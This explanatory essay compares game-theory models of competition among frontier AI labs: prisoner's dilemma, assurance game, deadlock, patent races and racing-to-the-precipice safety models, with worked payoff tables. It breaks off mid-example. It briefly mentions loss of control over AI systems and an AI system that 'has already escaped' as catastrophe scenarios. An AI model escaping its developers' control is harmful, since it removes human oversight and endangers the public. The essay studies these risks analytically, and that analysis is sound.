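# Is frontier AI development a commons problem or a patent race?

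## What do the three models say, and why does the choice between them matter?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and investors, and each expects to earn more if its models lead. They also share a risk, because a bad enough failure at one lab, such as people losing control of an AI system, would hurt the other labs and everyone else. Three models from economics and game theory describe situations like this: the commons problem, the patent race and the assurance game. In each model, labs might spend too little on safety for a different reason.

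In the summer of 2026, many lab leaders and employees said that AI development may have to slow down and that no lab can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace by September. If the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, some of the remedies for one are wrong for them.

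### Some terms from game theory

In economics, a game is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the others do. The parties are called players, and a payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A choice is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

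The prisoner's dilemma is the famous example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. Two suspects are held in separate cells and offered the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole, while if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Confessing is dominant because it leaves each suspect better off whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners.

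In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A buyer may pay extra for good brakes, but the pedestrians they also protect have no part in the sale.

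### Three reasons to spend too little on safety

Safety investment here means the money, computing power, staff time or delay that a lab spends on lowering the risk from its models.

In a commons problem, several users share a resource and each bears only part of the damage it causes, so they overuse it. Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in 1968 with a story about herdsmen on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the income from it, while all the herdsmen share the wear on the grass, so everyone keeps adding cows until they ruin the pasture. A frontier lab that speeds up is in a similar position. It keeps the revenue but counts only its own share of the added catastrophe risk. The share that falls on others is the hazard externality. In this account, even a lab with no competitors would invest too little in safety as long as outsiders bore some of the harm.

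In a patent race, firms spend on research to be first, and the first gets all or most of the reward, with or without a legal patent. Askell and colleagues expect something similar among AI companies if each values second place less than first, and third less than second. If one lab cuts its testing to save time, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. In this model, safety investment is low because it takes time. Even a lab that would pay for all the damage it did would hurry more than the labs would jointly choose, because part of its gain from arriving early is a rival's loss. The analogy depends on a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues grant that this advantage may turn out to be weak, because latecomers can use the leader's research. AI development may also have no end point, in which case a company would have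 to keep defending its lead.

In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the others do and to defect if they do not. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story that *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* credits to Rousseau. In the story, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone will probably catch nothing. A lab in this position would prefer to slow down alongside its rivals, but it races because it doubts that they would slow down too.

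### Two labs, three games

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to be careful or fast, without seeing the other's choice. A careful lab develops slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and a fast lab develops at full speed. The numbers below are invented.

- If both labs make the same choice, they split the market and earn 5 each.
- If only one is fast, it takes 3 from the other, so the market splits 8 to 2. That 3 is the prize: the extra reward for leading, over what a lab would earn as one among equals.
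- A fast lab earns 1 more in any case, because its sales start sooner.
- If at least one lab is fast, there is a risk of catastrophe, which costs each lab 3 on average. Two fast labs create no more risk than one.

Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma (each lab's expected loss from a catastrophe: 3)**

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 6 |
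| **A fast** | 6, −1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 8 + 1 − 3 = 6 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 by being careful and 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 by being fast. Being fast is therefore dominant for A and, by symmetry, for B. The only equilibrium is for both to be fast and earn 3 each, although each would earn 5 if both were careful.

Now change one number, and let the catastrophe cost each lab 5 on average.

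**Assurance game (expected loss: 5)**

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −3, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, −3 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful (5 over 4), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (1 over −3). That makes two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are fast, and the labs can get stuck in the second, which is worse. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from being fast. A therefore needs to trust B enough to put *p* above 0.8 before being careful is the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because A does better by being fast even when B is certain to be careful.

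Finally, suppose that outsiders bear all of the harm and the labs none.

**Deadlock (expected loss: 0)**

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | 2, 9 |
| **A fast** | 9, 2 | 6, 6 |

In deadlock, going fast is again the dominant strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both labs to go fast. This time neither lab regrets the outcome, because each gets 6 rather than the 5 it would get if both were slow. Both labs would therefore refuse a common rule that they would accept in the prisoner's dilemma, meaning a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every lab at once. The table doesn't include the losses of the people who would get hurt, because they are not players.

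With these numbers, deadlock turns into a prisoner's dilemma when a lab's own expected loss passes 1, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game when it passes 4. Even if the technology became no more dangerous, a court could cause these shifts by making labs pay for more of the damage. A smaller prize can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the loss stays at 3 and the prize falls from 3 to 1, a lab that is fast alone earns 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, which is less than the 5 it gets when both are careful.

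*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same switch between games in a model of two countries. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but it puts both countries at risk. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from pulling ahead outweighs the shared risk, and otherwise in a game with two equilibria, like the assurance game above. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, finds a similar switch by varying the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, and adds that deadlock is possible when that probability is very low.

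A lab may go fast out of greed, to get ahead of a careful rival, or out of fear that the rival will be fast too. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) gives such fear as the reason players in a stag hunt miss the better equilibrium. In the tables, greed is what a lab gains by being fast against a careful rival: 4 in deadlock, 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the assurance game. Fear is what it saves by being fast against a fast rival, which is 4 in all three games. This value is constant because the example assumes that a single fast lab creates the whole risk, so a careful lab facing a fast one gives up its market and gets no safety in return.

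Suppose instead that each fast lab adds a risk of its own that costs every lab 5, so two fast labs cost each of them 10. Being careful is then the dominant strategy, since it earns a lab 5 rather than 4 against a careful rival and −3 rather than −4 against a fast one, and the dilemma disappears. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) calls this kind of game harmony. If each fast lab adds a cost of 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. No value of the added cost produces an assurance game in this example. So it matters a good deal whether one reckless lab is enough to cause the catastrophe or whether every lab that slows down removes some of the danger.

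### Causes and payoff patterns

More than one of these names can be right at once. "Commons problem" and "patent race" name causes of the payoffs, namely who bears the harm and who gets the reward. "Prisoner's dilemma", "assurance game" and "deadlock" name the pattern of payoffs that all the causes together produce. Labs can be in a commons problem and a patent race at the same time, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the contest for the prize and the hazard externality as separate forces. In the example, the prize of 3 represents the patent race and the harm outside a lab's own payoff represents the commons problem, but a reader couldn't work out either one from the finished table alone.

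The assurance game therefore fits awkwardly with the other two models, because distrust can keep labs from slowing down only where the prize and the harm have already produced an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs would race even if they trusted each other completely.

The same cause can also lead to different patterns. Hardin's pasture fits the many-player prisoner's dilemma only loosely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though writers often present it as one. A few cows do the grass no noticeable damage, and once the pasture is bare, one more cow changes nothing. In the strict many-player dilemma, every extra cooperator raises the total payoff, but on the pasture the total peaks well before everyone has stayed away, because an empty pasture is a waste. A commons model of AI can therefore recommend going slower without recommending a standstill.

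Two labs may also face different patterns. Suppose B would lose 5 in a catastrophe and A would lose only 3, or believes it would. A will go fast whatever B does. B would be careful if A were, but it can see that A will go fast, so it does too. The encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. When labs disagree about how dangerous AI is, the least worried one may lead the others to go fast.

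### What a good model has to predict

Both labs being fast is an equilibrium in all three tables, so racing alone doesn't show which game the labs are in. Their public appeals for restraint are not much better as evidence. In every table a lab earns more when its rival is careful, even in deadlock (9 against 6 for a fast lab), so it has a reason to recommend caution to others whatever it plans to do itself. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rival would be careful. It would be careful too in the assurance game, but would go fast and take the prize in the other two.

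That experiment is hard to run on real companies, but a model can predict how safety investment responds when rivals, rewards or risks change. If the hazard externality is the main cause, investment should rise when labs have to pay for more of the harm they do, and a rival's progress should affect it less. If the prize is the main cause, investment should fall as rivals get closer and recover when leading becomes less valuable. If the labs are in an assurance game and distrust is keeping them from investing more, credible inspections should raise investment even though no payoff has changed.

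The choice of model also affects which remedy seems likely to work, and can decide the answer before anyone has looked at the evidence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and concludes that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman (2025) see a "trust dilemma" in the two countries' race to superintelligence and recommend cooperation. Both papers are about states, but the choice of game can also decide which remedy is recommended for companies. Inspections that let each lab check on the other may be enough in an assurance game, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a lab that sees its rival being careful learns only that it can safely overtake. Inspections are more useful when the game is repeated, because labs can then punish any cheating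 they detect.

Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will choose a stronger remedy than necessary, but it will still work. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will choose an agreement that no lab has a reason to keep, and the labs will go on racing. In deadlock, the labs would not even want an agreement, so any restraint would have to come from outside.

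## Why can a race for one prize make firms spend too much and hurry?

Economists at first expected markets to do too little research. Kenneth Arrow gave the standard argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Knowledge is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so an inventor has trouble charging everyone who benefits. *The Economics of Knowledge* (Pollock 2008) explains that ideas are also hard to sell, because a buyer won't pay much for an idea of unknown quality but no longer needs to pay once the seller has revealed it. Research is also risky, and a firm may avoid risks that society could easily bear. An invention's appropriability is the share of its value to society that the inventor can keep. When that share is below one, some research that would benefit society loses money for the firm that does it.

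Yoram Barzel pointed out in 1968 that firms competing to be first may introduce inventions too early. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the cost of developing a product falls each year, so a firm would earn nothing by launching now, 10 by launching next year and 20 by launching the year after. A firm with no rivals waits the two years, because that is the best date. If there is a rival, each firm can take the whole market by launching slightly before the other, so they keep choosing earlier dates until the product launches two years early and earns nothing instead of 20.

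Arrow's argument and Barzel's can both be right about the same invention. From the late 1970s, economists built models of research races to find out which effect is larger.

### A race with a random finish

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race between *n* identical firms in which the first to make a discovery gets the whole prize. A firm's spending determines its discovery rate *x*, the chance per year that it succeeds given that it has not succeeded yet, but the date of discovery is still random. A firm with a rate of 0.2 has about a 2% chance of success in any tenth of a year, and working alone it would wait five years on average. Economists call this process memoryless because a firm that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to a discovery than one that has just started.

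Each firm chooses its rate once, at the start, and pays a cost *c*(*x*) for it. Let *V* be the prize, *r* the yearly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth for each year of waiting) and *a* the sum of the rivals' rates. The chance that nobody has made the discovery by time *t* is e^(−(*x* + *a*)*t*). Multiplying this by the firm's own rate, the prize and the discount factor e^(−*rt*), and adding up over all future dates, gives the firm's expected payoff:

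*xV* / (*r* + *x* + *a*) − *c*(*x*)

The firm does best to raise *x* until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in. Writing *c*′ for the cost of that little more, the condition is:

*c*′(*x*) = (*r* + *a*)*V* / (*r* + *x* + *a*)²

Now suppose that a single planner ran all *n* firms to maximise their combined payoff, and that the prize equals the discovery's full value to society. The planner would set each firm's rate so that:

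*c*′(*x*) = *rV* / (*r* + *nx*)²

In the race, the rivals' rates add up to (*n* − 1)*x*, so the two right-hand sides differ only in their numerators, which are *r* + (*n* − 1)*x* for the firm and *r* for the planner. The *r* term is the benefit of having the discovery sooner. The (*n* − 1)*x* term is business stealing, the income the firm gets by beating a rival that would have made the same discovery a little later. The firm values that income, but the group gains nothing from it because the rival loses as much. With two or more firms, each therefore spends more than the planner would choose.

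In an example with two firms, a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 10%, each firm pays 3*x*² for a discovery rate of *x* per year. Each firm chooses a rate of 0.2, and the discovery takes 2.5 years on average. The planner would choose about 0.13 for each firm, which raises the average to 3.9 years. At the firms' chosen rate, a small increase in one firm's rate raises its expected winnings by 1.2 per unit, of which 0.8 is taken from the rival's expected winnings. The race produces the discovery sooner, but it lowers the firms' combined payoff from 0.62 under the planner's choice to 0.56.

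Loury found a second source of waste when new firms can enter freely. Each newcomer lowers the chances of winning for the firms already in the race but doesn't take that into account, so too many firms enter.

### Do more rivals make each firm try harder?

In Loury's model each firm tries less hard as the number of rivals grows, because its chance of winning falls while its bill stays the same. The total effort still rises. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result for each firm. In their version, firms pay for research year by year and stop when somebody wins. Leaving out any fixed entry cost, the expected payoff becomes:

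(*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *x* + *a*)

At the best rate, *c*′(*x*) equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. A firm that wins today collects the prize but gives up its place in the race. More rivals make that place worth less, so each firm gains more by winning now and works harder.

The table compares the two versions, using the numbers from the example above. The only difference between them is when firms pay.

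| Firms | Rate per firm, cost paid at the start | Average wait | Rate per firm, cost paid each year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.5 years | 0.13 | 3.8 years |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1.5 years | 0.15 | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.8 years | 0.16 | 0.6 years |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as Vickers (1985) notes in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, it compares a lump sum with a yearly flow. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm can spend faster and still spend less in total because the race ends sooner. Here, a firm's expected total spending falls from about 0.19 with two firms to 0.05 with ten. Vickers also combined the two versions, treating laboratories as an upfront cost and researchers as a running cost, and found that more rivals could raise or lower each firm's effort. A frontier lab, which pays for both computing hardware and staff, is probably closest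 to this mixed case.

The overspending doesn't depend on when firms pay. A planner in Lee and Wilde's model would set *c*′(*x*) equal to the prize minus the combined value of the race to all the firms, since a discovery ends the race for everyone. A single firm subtracts only its own share of that value, so it spends more. Lee and Wilde list four of Loury's conclusions and find that only two depend on his cost assumption. The other two are that each firm spends too much and that too many firms enter.

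Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modeled a similar race in 1980, in which each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total rate. Vickers explains that each firm then works at the efficient scale, but there may be too many or too few firms. Jennifer Reinganum let firms change their effort during the race. In her model effort rises over time, but Vickers traces this to two artificial assumptions: the race must end by a fixed date, and the prize keeps its full present value however late it comes, although costs are discounted. When he removes both, effort is constant and the same as in Lee and Wilde's model. This makes sense because the race is memoryless, so if nobody wins on Monday, firms face the same race on Tuesday.

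### Undiscovered inventions as a common pool

The waste from racing can also be described as a commons problem. Pankaj Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, treats undiscovered inventions as a common pool. Any firm may search the pool, and an invention that one firm finds is no longer there for the others, like a fish caught from a shared lake.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that there are 10 possible lines of research, 2 of which would lead to an invention worth 1 to society. Nobody knows which two. Each firm picks one line at random, without knowing what the others picked, and pays 0.1 to explore it. Firms that find the same invention have equal chances of getting the patent.

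All *n* firms miss a given line with probability 0.9^*n*, so the expected value of what they find is 2(1 − 0.9^*n*). Adding a firm to the *n* already searching raises that value by 0.2 × 0.9^*n*. The first firm adds 0.2, the seventh adds 0.106 and the eighth adds 0.096. The eighth adds less than it costs, so seven firms are best for society.

A firm decides whether to enter based on what it would get, rather than what it would add. It would get the average, which is the expected value of all the discoveries divided by the number of firms. If winners keep the full value of their inventions, firms enter until that average falls to 0.1, which happens after the sixteenth firm.

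| Firms | Expected value found | Total cost | Net gain to society | Added by the last firm | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| 16 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.041 | 0.102 |
| 17 | 1.67 | 1.70 | −0.03 | 0.037 | 0.098 |

The sixteenth firm expects to collect 0.10 but adds only 0.04 to the total. The other 0.06 comes from inventions that somebody else would have found. Hardin's herdsman makes the same calculation when he adds a cow, because part of what the new cow eats would have fed the others. Sixteen firms find more inventions than seven firms would, but their spending uses up over nine-tenths of the possible net gain.

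Low appropriability works against this. If winners keep only half the value of an invention, one firm just breaks even and a second would lose money, so one firm enters where seven would be best. Research goes from too little to too much at an appropriability of about 0.67, where exactly seven firms break even. That figure is the value an additional firm adds at the best level of entry (about 0.1) divided by the average value each firm would collect there if it kept everything (0.149). If the pool were so large that searchers never got in each other's way, the two values would be equal, and firms wouldn't overspend even if they kept everything. Overspending begins at a lower appropriability when the search is more crowded.

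Some of the waste comes from several firms doing the same work. If firms could see which lines others had taken, ten firms could take one line each and find both inventions for a total cost of 1, leaving a net gain of 1 instead of 0.34. Business stealing can happen without duplicated work, since a firm can take a prize from a rival that was pursuing it by a different method.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) extend the commons argument to the choice of research problems. In their model, competing researchers crowd into the most rewarding problems and tackle them too soon. In equilibrium, the research is worth only as much in total as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

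So a patent race can be a commons problem even if the technology is perfectly safe. Firms overuse a shared resource, the stock of prizes, and this harms the other firms in the race. In the commons problem that worries people about AI, many of those harmed are outsiders who are exposed to the risk of a catastrophe.

### When firms can see who is ahead

In a memoryless race, unlike most races, no firm can ever pull ahead, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. They built three models in which past work counts, and found that a follower may give up very early.

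Their first model has two firms whose chance of discovery grows with experience. Neither can speed up, and one starts slightly before the other. The race would be profitable for one firm alone but not for two firms that both stayed to the end. The later firm therefore drops out immediately, however small the head start. Both firms would lose money at first and hope to earn it back as they gained experience. The leader is the first to reach the point where staying is profitable even if its rival also stays. The leader will not quit after that, so the follower, which would still lose money by staying, must. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to avoid the expense. This holds even if the follower would have had nearly as good a chance of winning as the leader had it stayed.

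The follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. In their second model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A follower can get lucky, make the preliminary invention first and become the favourite, so both firms may compete until one of them has made it.

In the third model, firms need a fixed number of steps to finish, and in each round they can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost. They learn what a rival did only after the round, which makes leapfrogging possible. If the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3, then firms that are level with six steps to go both take two steps every round. They finish in three rounds, and each spends 9 for an even chance at 20, so each expects a profit of only 1. A single firm would have taken one step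 in each of six rounds and kept 14, so the race halves the time but triples total spending from 6 to 18.

A firm that falls two steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to a walk, the less expensive pace. When the gap is one step, each firm chooses its pace at random in equilibrium. If the leader always ran, the follower would quit and the leader could walk, but if the leader always walked, the follower would run and catch up. With one step left for the leader and two for the follower, the leader runs 70% of the time and the follower quits 80% of the time. Doubling the prize to 40 makes the leader run 85% of the time and keeps tied firms running for a longer part of the race. Fudenberg and colleagues count this extra effort as waste unless the earlier discovery is worth the added cost.

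Secrecy keeps this race going. The sooner firms learn about each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to make the follower quit. As the delay shrinks to nothing, firms compete only when they are exactly level. Inspections could therefore slow a race, even without building trust, by showing a firm that it has no hope of winning. They could also speed it up if a firm that thought it was comfortably ahead learned that its rival was level.

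Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar conclusion in 1985 using a model in which firms respond to each other's moves and face no uncertainty about the research itself. One firm usually dominates and behaves as if its rival did not exist. Being closer to the finish, valuing the prize more, being more patient and being better at research all help a firm dominate. In a second version, one firm only wants to stop the other from winning, and that motive gives it an advantage. A lab that races because it fears what a rival would do with the technology would be in a similar position.

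Two years later, Harris and Vickers restored the uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis describes a version like a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. The firms compete fiercely only when they are close together. Once one has a lead, both reduce their effort but don't stop, and the leader will very probably win. In a race to complete a fixed number of stages, effort is also highest near the end. These results are theoretical, and a laboratory test, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, gave them only limited support.

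What happens after the race also matters, especially if another race follows. Vickers models a sequence of races and finds that intense competition to sell the product tends to let one firm pull further ahead, while milder competition lets the lead pass between firms. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation*, likewise model competition as discouraging laggards from innovating and encouraging firms that are closely matched.

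The leading firm may have a weaker or a stronger reason to race than its challengers. Arrow argued that a monopolist has a weaker reason to pursue inventions that cut production costs, because part of what it earns with the cheaper process only replaces profits it already makes. Richard Gilbert stresses in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that this comparison assumes the monopolist is safe from competition. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 now and would earn 15 with a new technology, so it gains 5 by inventing. If a challenger would otherwise invent it and leave each of them earning 5, the monopolist gains 10 by inventing first, because it earns 15 instead of 5, while the challenger would gain 5. Gilbert and David Newbery used this argument in 1982 to explain why monopolies persist. Reinganum replied that when discovery dates are uncertain, the monopolist's research also brings forward the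 end of its present profits, so it may still spend less than the challenger.

### When does the theory predict too much research?

Most of these models assume that the loser gets nothing, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, compares two extremes in a two-firm race with Lee and Wilde's running costs. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, each firm chooses a discovery rate of 0.167, although 0.085 would be best for the two together. The discovery takes three years on average instead of almost six. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, both firms get 0.23 whoever wins, so each hopes the other will pay for the research. Each then chooses a rate of 0.073, although 0.129 would be best for the two together, and the discovery takes almost seven years on average instead of about four.

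Between these extremes, firms spend too much exactly when still being in the race is worth more to them than losing it. Each firm's effort then harms the other, because a discovery by one leaves its rival worse off. If losing is worth more, because the loser can copy cheaply, a discovery by one firm benefits its rival, and both spend too little. Dividing the reward differently can therefore correct the error. In the winner-take-all example, the two firms would choose the best rate if the same total reward of 0.23 were split, with about 0.16 going to the winner and 0.07 to the loser.

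The other condition concerns outsiders. Doraszelski's comparison, like Loury's, initially leaves out customers and firms in other industries that benefit without paying, and their benefits were the reason for Arrow's pessimism. They can be added to Loury's race by letting the winner keep only a share *s* of what the discovery is worth to society. The firm's condition for its best rate is then the same as before, multiplied by *s*. Comparing it with the planner's condition shows that firms spend too much if

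*s* > *r* / (*r* + (*n* − 1)*x*)

where *x* is the rate that the planner would choose. In the earlier example with two firms, the switch comes at a share of about 0.44. With ten firms it comes at about 0.19, because with more rivals, more of what a firm wins is at somebody else's expense. A lower discount rate also lowers the threshold. When waiting costs society little, there is little public benefit from a faster discovery to set against the business stealing.

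The theory therefore predicts that several closely matched firms will overspend when the winner keeps much of the value and second place earns little. It predicts too little research when most of the benefit goes to others or copying is cheap. If one firm is far enough ahead, the wasteful competition may fade, though the leader may still do too little research because it can't capture all the benefits. Pollock's review finds that many results in this literature depend on the model, but that the models broadly agree firms can do too much research or too little.

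Whether frontier AI labs rush depends heavily on what second place is worth. Askell and colleagues raised the possibility that latecomers could use the leader's research cheaply. If they can do so cheaply enough, the same theory that predicts a rush when the winner takes all predicts that labs would hold back and let a rival pay for the next advance.

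## What happens to safety when it slows a firm in such a race?

In the races described so far, a firm that hurries wastes money but endangers nobody. In a newer group of models, each firm decides both whether to race and how careful to be, and being careful slows it down.

### A lead can pay for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that most later modelling papers cite. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

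A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without any ill will if second place earns it almost nothing. Enmity therefore represents the prize, which is the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model this way and shows that enmity falls if the winner has to give away part of its profits.

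Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let *Δ* be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options. It can lose, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, which is worth about *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, so the best team chooses:

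*s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if *Δ* is at least as large as *e*

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and their enmity is 0.5. The capability gap is 0.2, so A chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. B gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, and it would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If A chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, B would get 0.3 by losing but almost 0.4 by overtaking, so A would lose the race. Both teams would prefer complete safety, which would be worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But if A were completely safe, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8.

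At an enmity of 1, A's safety level falls to 0.2. At 0.2 or less, A can afford complete safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety, because it has nobody to outrun and would lose everything in a disaster. Because the model leaves out outsiders, all its risk comes from competition, unlike in the commons account.

### More teams and more information

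Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for three cases: no team knows any capability (not even its own), each team knows only its own, and every team knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
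| 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *µ* = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *µ* = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

When *µ* is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by skimping on safety. When *µ* is 5, skill usually decides the race, and the risk is much lower.

More teams usually mean more risk, but the reason depends on what the teams know about capability. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, which averages *µ*/(*n* + 1) with *n* teams. When *µ* is 1, the average lead shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm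 only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected harm from the cut falls as teams are added. The equilibrium safety level is the smaller of *µ*/(*en*) and 1.

The exception is the fall from 3% to 1% in the middle column. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, since it will probably lose anyway. When skill matters a lot, a disaster requires a weak winner, which is unlikely with five teams because all of them would have to be weak.

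Ignorance is always safest in this model, but once teams have some information, giving them more doesn't always add risk. With *µ* at 1, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 56% risk, and telling them each other's capabilities lowers it to 42%. With *µ* at 5, the same disclosure raises the risk from 3% to 10%, because strong teams that would have been careful can now see when a rival is close behind. Higher enmity never lowers the risk. Raising it to 1 in the first row gives 50%, 67% and 67%.

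These results seem to conflict with those of Fudenberg and colleagues, in whose models a follower who quickly learns of a rival's progress quits, and the race becomes less intense. The results differ because Fudenberg and colleagues' follower has to pay for research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competing costs nothing, so the runner-up never drops out, and the leader has to stay ahead of a team that will not win. Frontier labs pay a great deal to compete, so a lab that learned it was hopelessly behind might well leave the race.

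### Are two rivals better than ten?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that extra rivals can make firms less reckless. In this model, every firm brings a product to market, not only the winner. Looser restrictions make a firm's product stronger, but the loosest restrictions at any firm determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone. A firm that loosens its restrictions is therefore in danger whether or not it wins the market, and extra rivals do little to reduce that danger. They reduce the benefit of looser restrictions, however, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide a contest among ten firms than one between two. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two is the most dangerous number of firms as long as the firm that values winning most would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

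So the effect of extra competitors depends partly on whether a lab that cuts corners and loses is still dangerous. Polborn's assumption is better if the losing lab's system is on the market anyway or has already escaped, while Armstrong and colleagues' assumption is better if the leader's system makes all the others irrelevant.

Firms in Polborn's model also end up equally reckless, even if some want to win much more than others. A firm that is more careful than the most reckless one loses market share without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match that firm's. The firm that most wants to win sets the level for all of them. For the same reason, having no restrictions is always one of the equilibria.

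A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the more familiar conclusion that competition reduces safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

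A much simpler contest, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The probability that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe is half the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that spent everything on speed has a 50% chance of causing one. A firm gains 1 if it wins safely, and every firm loses 1 if the winner causes a catastrophe.

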